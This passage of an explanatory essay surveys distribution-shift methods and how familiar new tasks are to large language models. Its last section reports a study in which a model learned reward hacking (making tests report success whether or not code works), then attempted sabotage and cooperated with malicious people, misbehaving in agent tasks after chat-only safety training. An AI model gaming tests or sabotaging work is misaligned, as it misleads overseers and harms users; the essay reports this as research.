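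*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports the logarithmic loss on a task of this kind. Ordinary training gave 0.36 in training and 1.44 in the test. IRM with its usual penalty gave 0.69 in both, but 0.69 is ln 2, the loss of a model that always answers "50%". A model that used the digit and ignored the colour would get 0.56. The penalty is also zero for a model that ignores its input, because such a model is equally uninformative in every environment. The paper's own variant reached 0.64 in the test.

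*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on another set of coloured digits and also found IRM no better than ordinary training. Removing the colour worked perfectly, but that requires knowing which feature to remove. IRM failed more clearly when *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the stable feature and the digit the unstable one.

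In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski identified a more basic problem. They proved that, in a linear model, the method finds the right features only if there are more environments than unstable features. Suppose a photograph has two unstable features, ground colour and sky brightness. For cows, they average 2 and 1 in one country and 1 and 2 in another, with the signs reversed for camels. Their sum averages 3 for cows in both countries, so it appears stable. In a third country, where both features average −1 for cows, the sum is negative on average, as it was for camels, so the model would tend to mistake cows for camels. Training on data from that country too would have revealed that the sum is unstable. But photographs may have hundreds of unstable features, and few collections come from hundreds of distinct environments.

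For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised loss and behaves like the ideal predictor on the training environments. On data far enough from those environments, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the unstable correlations reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no guarantee for nonlinear models, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

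IRM's assumption can also contradict the one behind label-shift correction. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at another, a patient with a positive screening result is more likely to be ill there. By IRM's criterion, the test result is unstable and the model should discard it, whereas label-shift correction keeps the result and recalculates the chance of illness. Choosing between these remedies requires knowing whether the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes a test result, or the inputs cause the label.

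### Training for the worst distribution nearby

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does not try to identify what has changed. The developer picks a distance d and a radius ρ, and chooses the model with the lowest risk under the worst distribution within that radius:

minimise over h: max R_Q(h), over all Q with d(Q, P) ≤ ρ

This remedy assumes that the real target lies inside the ball. Whether it does depends heavily on the choice of distance. For example, two changes could occur at a clinic where 80% of the patients are exactly 30 years old and 20% are exactly 70.

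| Change | KL(Q‖P) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| The share of 70-year-olds rises from 20% to 80% | 0.83 | 24 years |
| A software fault adds one month to every recorded age | infinite | 0.08 years |

Of the two changes, a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball of radius 1 contains only the first, and a Wasserstein ball with a radius of one year contains only the second. New values make the KL divergence infinite, so a KL ball around the training data contains only reweightings of the existing examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions in which the examples have moved, so training against it favours models whose loss changes slowly as the input changes.

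DRO can help when the developer knows which groups may become more common. Suppose model A is the earlier screening test, which errs on 5% of young people and 20% of old people, and model B errs on 10% of both. In the source, where 80% of people are young, A's overall error is 8% and B's is 10%. A developer who minimises the worst group's error would choose B. If the share of young people then falls to 20%, B's error stays at 10% while A's rises to 17%.

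The KL ball would lead to a different choice if it could reweight individual patients. The worst distribution would then give extra weight to whichever patients the model gets wrong, regardless of age. With a radius of 0.83, just large enough to include the older population, the worst-case error is 58% for A and 63% for B, so A looks better again. When the loss only counts errors, this worst case depends only on the source error rate, so DRO ranks the models in the same order as ordinary training.

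A model can also be trained to do well on the worst training environment, rather than on the worst distribution in the ball. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this amounts to ordinary training with some set of weights on the environments. It can therefore prepare a model for mixtures of the hospitals in the training data, but it does not identify the bill as an unstable clue.

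Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* that methods based on the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and similar measures have proved ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

### Learning how the data change

The most common response to change over time is to retrain on recent data, which assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past. Imagine that the average wait at a clinic rises by one minute a month, and that each month's figure contains noise with a variance of 100. A forecast that averages the last k months lags (k + 1)/2 months behind, so its mean squared error, apart from next month's own noise, is

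((k + 1)/2)² + 100/k.

The error is 101 with one month of data, because of the noise, and 160 with 24 months, because of the lag. Six months is best, with an error of about 29. A straight line fitted to the last 24 months and extended by one month has an error of 18, but it relies on the stronger assumption that the trend continues. If waiting times level off, the line will keep rising for a while.

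Online learning updates the model after every new example or batch. It can follow slow changes, but it reacts only after they have happened. In *Prospective Learning*, the Future Learning Collective (2022) tested two standard online methods on a task whose labels swapped at regular intervals. Both usually had high error just after a swap. In an extreme case, if cats and dogs exchanged labels every night, a model retrained each evening on that day's photographs would be wrong about every photograph the next day. A learner that detected the pattern could keep two models and alternate between them, without needing new examples after a swap.

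In what the Future Learning Collective calls prospective learning, the learner returns a sequence of models, one for each future date, instead of a single model. This approach allows the distribution to change but assumes that the pattern of change is regular enough to learn. The group conjectures that some sequences of distributions are too irregular for any amount of data to help.

Drift-Resilient TabPFN (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), a version of the table model TabPFN, applies a similar idea. It is trained on artificial tables, each generated from a network of causes and effects in which some links change in strength over time. A second such network takes the date as input and determines these changes. The model thus learns what gradual drift typically looks like and can extend it beyond the last date in the training data.

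On 18 datasets, the method's accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest existing methods, and its AUC was 0.832 versus 0.786. Training and prediction together took about 11 seconds on average. This is one of the clearer successes among the remedies, although eight of the datasets were artificial and the method suits fairly small tables. It has no obvious way to predict an unprecedented change, such as a new definition of the disease next year.

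### Does any of this beat ordinary training?

Comparisons between these methods are easy to get wrong, because researchers may tune their own method more carefully than the baseline or choose its settings using the target labels. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every method equally in their DomainBed benchmark, ordinary training (ERM) was very hard to beat.

That was still true in 2025. According to the review in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025), methods that align features, look for invariant relations or alter the training images had not consistently outperformed ERM under fair rules for choosing settings. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) likewise cites work from 2025 in which carefully tuned ordinary training remained highly competitive. Helli and colleagues report that none of the 13 methods in Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over the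 years, consistently beat ERM either.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its instructions. The AUC was 0.996 on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 on prompts from unseen datasets. Standard fixes, including adversarial training and reweighting, did not close the gap.

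Averaging is the main exception. Some developers train several networks and combine their predictions. Others, as in a method called SWAD, average the weights of one network over many steps of its training. Vuong and colleagues report that such methods beat ERM by a wide margin. They argue that any successful model must be optimal on all the training environments, and that its features must keep all the information in the input about the stable causes of the label. Aligning features can violate the second condition by deleting useful information along with the differences between datasets. Combining networks makes such losses less likely, since one network may have learned to recognize a cow by its horns and another by its outline.

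Vuong and colleagues also list what would guarantee success. A model that is optimal on the training environments will succeed if its features depend only on the stable causes, if those environments together cover every combination of stable and unstable features, or if it is trained on every change to the input that leaves the stable causes alone. Developers with a handful of environments cannot verify any of these conditions. The method Vuong and colleagues propose aligns features while trying to keep the useful information, and it did better than the alternatives in all their experiments.

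### Collecting target data instead

A few target labels can reveal failures that no amount of unlabelled data would. In the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, the model would get all five wrong if it were tested on five labelled target examples, which would be strong evidence that it fails on the target data. A model that was right at least half of the time would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of making five errors in a row.

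Target labels can also improve the model. Zeng and colleagues used census data from US states to predict people's income, whether they had moved, and whether they had public health insurance. They wrote each row as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on the numbers from one state. They then trained it further on 32 labelled people from another state. For insurance, the extra training raised performance by 1.2 percentage points on average over 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. It helped more where the relation between inputs and label had changed more, and methods without target labels have the least information in those cases.

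The comparison even understates the value of target labels, because the network without extra training had also used 32 of them to choose its settings. On two of the three tasks, splitting 64 labels evenly between training and choosing settings worked better than using all 64 to choose settings. But 32 labels are far too few for a state to measure how accurate the result is, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 24 percentage points at 95% confidence.

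Training can use both labelled and unlabelled target data. Ganin and colleagues trained a model on computer-generated images of 43 traffic signs and added ten labelled photographs of each sign. They got the best results when they combined these 430 labels with adversarial training on about 31,000 unlabelled photographs.

Dwork and colleagues prove a less encouraging result about the worst case. They study hospitals that want a model for a rural population unlike any in their data. No method can guarantee a low error there, so they set a more modest goal, which is to do about as well as the worst model that performs well on all the observed populations. A small labelled sample from the target does not reduce the amount of source data needed for this goal. It makes a difference only once it is nearly large enough to learn from by itself, which takes about

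(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

labels, ignoring constants, where d is the VC dimension and ε the permitted excess error. For a linear rule on nine measurements, with ε = δ = 0.05, that is about 5,200 labels. The theorem allows for the most unfavourable combination of populations. US states are much more alike, so a network trained in one of them may need only a small adjustment in another, and 32 labels can be enough to make it.

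## What counts as familiar to a large language model?

A large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To measure how far a new task is from the training data, we would need to know what those data are, and companies rarely disclose them. Training also has several stages, each with its own source distribution.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of words of text, much of it from the web. Developers then give it tasks, such as programming exercises, and reward successful attempts. The model generates these attempts itself, so the data change as it improves, much as in performative prediction. Later, users can put worked examples in the prompt. These can change the model's answers without changing its parameters, like the labelled table that TabPFN receives with the new rows. A task can therefore be rare on the web,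 common among the rewarded exercises and fully explained in the prompt.

An exact match with the training data is too strict a test of familiarity. A vocabulary of 1,000 common words can form 10³⁰ ten-word sequences. Even if only one in a trillion makes sense, 10¹⁸ remain, while a training set of ten trillion words contains at most about 10¹³ such sequences. Most long prompts are therefore new, and since models answer them anyway, some looser resemblance to the training data must be enough.

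### Four kinds of resemblance

Each row of the table changes one aspect of the request "Write a Python program that reads a list of numbers and prints them from smallest to largest."

| What changes | New request | Procedure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same, with several typos | The same |
| Format | The same program in Brainfuck, a language with eight one-character commands | The same, expressed very differently |
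| Subject | A list of patients' blood values instead of numbers | The same |
| Procedure | Print the numbers in order of their last digit | A different comparison |

Distances between texts can measure these differences poorly. The phrases "from largest to smallest" and "from smallest to largest" contain the same words, so a distance based on word counts is zero, but the correct output is reversed. A Brainfuck program and a Python program can both sort numbers while having almost no text in common.

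### Typos and leaked test questions

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice question set covering 57 subjects. They put a one-character typo in some of the words of each question.

| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
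| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These models are small, and the strongest lost the least. The cause of the losses is unclear. The web is full of typos, so typos in general should be familiar to the models. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points when 5% of the words had typos, but only 6 more when the share rose to 75%. If the damage came mainly from words the model could not recognise, the loss should have grown more steadily.

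Suresh and colleagues also measured unfamiliarity inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal state as a sum of features drawn from a list of thousands. Their score for an input adds the error of this description to a penalty for rare features. A feature that is active in a fraction p of the training examples adds ln((1 − p)/p) per unit of activity, which is 4.6 for p = 1% and 0 for p = 50%. In a small model they had trained on children's stories without typos, putting a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features. Outsiders can't calculate this score for a closed model. Like any distance between features, the score also can't detect differences in information that the network discards.

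A drop in score after a small change can also mean that the original score was too high. Test contamination occurs when test questions and their answers are in the training data, so that a model can recall an answer without working it out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new questions but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here, because the model is not independent of the test set.

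Researchers found signs of contamination in earlier models by altering or replacing test questions. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites two examples. Hugh Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that some models scored up to 8% lower on newly written school mathematics problems than on a well-known public set. Gupta and colleagues lowered accuracy on MMLU by up to 13% just by reordering the answer options. Those models are long out of date, but any public test can still leak into later training data.

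### Programs in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra tested models on familiar procedures in an unfamiliar format. They wrote 80 short programming problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence, and asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages. People invented these languages mostly as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The prompt included the language's documentation, and a solution counted only if it passed all six hidden tests.

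The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score across all models and five prompting methods was 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. By contrast, Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment with Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when the new format resembles a familiar one.

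The number of public code repositories in a programming language roughly indicates how often that language occurs in training data. Python has 684,596 repositories and Brainfuck has 2,028. But esoteric languages like Brainfuck are also difficult by design, even for people who know them, so the gap in model scores between them and Python does not measure familiarity alone. The scores also did not follow the repository counts, since models did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, than in Whitespace, which has 125.

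Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, on the same problems. The agents could test their code locally without limit and had three attempts at the hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda, the fifth language, because it ran too slowly. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting.

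| Language | Public repositories | Up to five rounds of feedback, no other tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% across the four languages. The low scores from March are therefore a poor measure of what a strong model can do with ordinary tools.

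For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code. On one problem, Opus wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python, an agent can name each memory cell and reuse arithmetic code that works, so it does most of the work in a familiar language. When the researchers forbade generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80, fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

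Even the 29 are many more than the 5 GPT-5.4 had solved without an agent's tools. This may be partly because the agent sees what a program really does in each test run, so it is collecting labelled data from the target. Weaker agents benefited less. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 4 of the Brainfuck problems with unlimited test runs, and 7 when it also received a library of working generator code. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 instead of 12, while written advice to use a generator made no difference.

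Scores on familiar programming tasks would not have predicted the agents' results in the rare languages. The six agents scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test based on real software repairs, but their averages in the rare languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5, which averaged 11.3%, was only 1.4 points behind GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Verified.

### New subjects and new procedures

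There is less evidence on changes of subject alone. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model to match the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions. On new questions of the same kind, the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Transfer to other topics depended on how closely the topics were related, as politics is to trust in institutions. Topics related in this way have similar patterns of opinion, but their questions may not have similar wording.

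To study changes of procedure, researchers have trained small models from scratch so that they know exactly what the training data contain. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes down intermediate steps before its answer. Their models learned to transform strings of letters. For example, a model might move each letter one place along the alphabet and then move the first letter to the end, so that CAT becomes DBU and then BUD. The models did well on familiar tasks but failed when the researchers changed the combination of operations, the length of the strings or the format of the prompt. They sometimes wrote fluent steps that led to a wrong answer. A little further training on the new kind of task restored much of the lost performance.

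These results show that a model can write out steps without having learned a general procedure, but it is much less clear that this finding applies to large models. The small models saw only a few operations on letters, and nothing in their training required a method that works for other lengths or formats. An LLM has seen a great many procedures in many formats, and developers may also have rewarded it for solving long problems.

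*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) tested whether such variety matters. Each prompt contained three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new triple. The right answer is "pen" after "dog cup dog, pen hat" and "hat" after "dog cup cup, pen hat".

In some training sets, every token had a fixed role, so "dog" might always be an A and "cup" always a B. A model could then use a shortcut, copying the second token of the new triple whenever the example ended in a token that was always a B. The researchers reversed the roles in the test, so the model might see "cup dog cup, hat pen". The right answer is "hat", but the shortcut gives "pen".

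All the models did well on new data in which tokens had the same roles as in training. When the roles were reversed, models trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those with larger vocabularies succeeded. Memorising each token's role was a perfectly reliable shortcut in training for both groups. But with 10,000 tokens, a model must memorise 10,000 roles to use the shortcut, while the rule stays the same. This may be why the models with larger vocabularies learned the rule.

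Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the models. They replaced the internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer switched accordingly. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer switched 5% of the time when there were two patterns and 95% of the time when there were ten. With two patterns, it almost always switched once the vocabulary reached 500 tokens. Models with small vocabularies also developed the signal if training continued long after they had become accurate. A simpler type of network, without the attention mechanism that LLMs use, gave similar results, so the variety of the data seems to matter more than the design of the network.

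This is a good reason not to generalise from models trained on a few letter puzzles. But Li and Webb's models were also small, and their task had a single shortcut, which the researchers had planted. Web text has many shortcuts, and nobody knows how much variety is needed to keep a model from relying on each one.

### Problems that nobody had solved

A problem without a known solution offers some protection against contamination, but a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution. Sharma and Chopra cite work by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, who ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system settled 13, eight of them by finding an existing solution in the literature.

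In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set ten research questions in a challenge called First Proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), they chose questions unlikely to be in the training data, and the models solved more than half within a week, with varying amounts of human help. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians met to grade a second round in June, in which four AI systems between them passed on seven of ten problems.

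In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

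No model could have copied these answers from its training data. The disagreement is about the methods.

### Were the methods familiar?

On one reading, the models applied known methods to problems where nobody had tried them. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two of the problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with a certain object from another field. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *A Discovery by Accident?*, vzocca argues that every technique in this result was already known and only the combination was new.

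The success rate also fits this reading. The 372 solved problems are about 9% of those attempted, so they may be the ones that happened to be solvable with existing methods.

On the other reading, the models generalise further than the distance from their training text suggests. Sauer considers the two problems as different as they could be and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) notes that the unit-distance result used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with "clever new ideas".

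Searching for counterexamples, which might need less insight, accounts for a minority of the results. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Both sides can accept most of this evidence, because they disagree partly about which kind of similarity to count. A proof that combines three known techniques for the first time is familiar if judged by its techniques, but new if judged by their combination. If mathematicians have 1,000 techniques, there are about 166 million ways to choose three of them, and papers contain only a small share of these combinations. Finding the right combination can be the hard part. Much of human mathematics is also familiar when judged by its techniques, so a model's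 use of known techniques does not show that it is limited in a way that mathematicians are not.

Some of the October results are harder to classify as familiar or new, even by the methods they use. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

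The training text may also be the wrong source to compare with. A computer can check many proofs and programs automatically, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for solving problems that appear in no book. Methods that look far from anything on the web could be close to methods the model practised during this training. If so, the open problems were more familiar to the model than they seem, but it had still learned the methods without reading them.

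### What would tell the two readings apart

Experts could rate how far each open problem is from known methods before any model attempts it. If models solved 30% of the problems rated near and 1% of those rated far, distance would matter a great deal. Similar rates would suggest that it matters little. Ratings made after a solution appears are less useful, because a combination of known methods can look obvious once someone has shown that it works.

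This comparison needs the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI published papers on 372 problems, but there were roughly 3,600 others. In Proofs and Prompts' collection of reactions, the mathematician Henry Wilton complains that OpenAI has not explained how it selected the problems. Leech and colleagues add that only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

Developers could also remove a method from the training data, as researchers removed images similar to the test images when they studied CLIP. For example, they could train a model without any paper that uses Sauer's trick and then give it the two problems. If the model solved them by reinventing the trick, that would be strong evidence for the second reading. A failure would be harder to interpret, since mathematicians without the trick had failed too. This experiment is unlikely because training a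 leading model is expensive, and a cheaper model might not solve the problems even if its training data included the papers.

New test problems can help if their designers control how the problems differ from the training data. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians behind First Proof aimed for problems that would require some originality and more than a mixture of standard techniques. A programming language invented after training would be new to the model, but if the problems still required only sorting and adding, they would test only how the model handles an unfamiliar format.

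### Safety training that covered only conversations

A model can also keep its abilities in a new setting but behave differently there. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied one case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a reward without doing the task, for instance by making the tests report success whether or not the code works. The researchers taught a model about such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked.

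The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious people. They then applied ordinary safety training, which rewarded the model for good answers to chat-like prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The safety training and the tests the model passed came from much the same distribution, but the agent tasks came from a different one. An average over a mixed test set could easily hide this problem. If 99% of the tests are chats in which the model never misbehaves, and it misbehaves in 30% of the rest, the overall rate of misbehaviour is only 0.3%.

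The researchers set up the conditions for cheating on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a model can behave well in conversation and still misbehave in agent tasks. More varied safety training reduced the problem, much as more varied data helped Li and Webb's models. The researchers also tried keeping the programming tasks the same but telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it was much less likely to misbehave in other ways.
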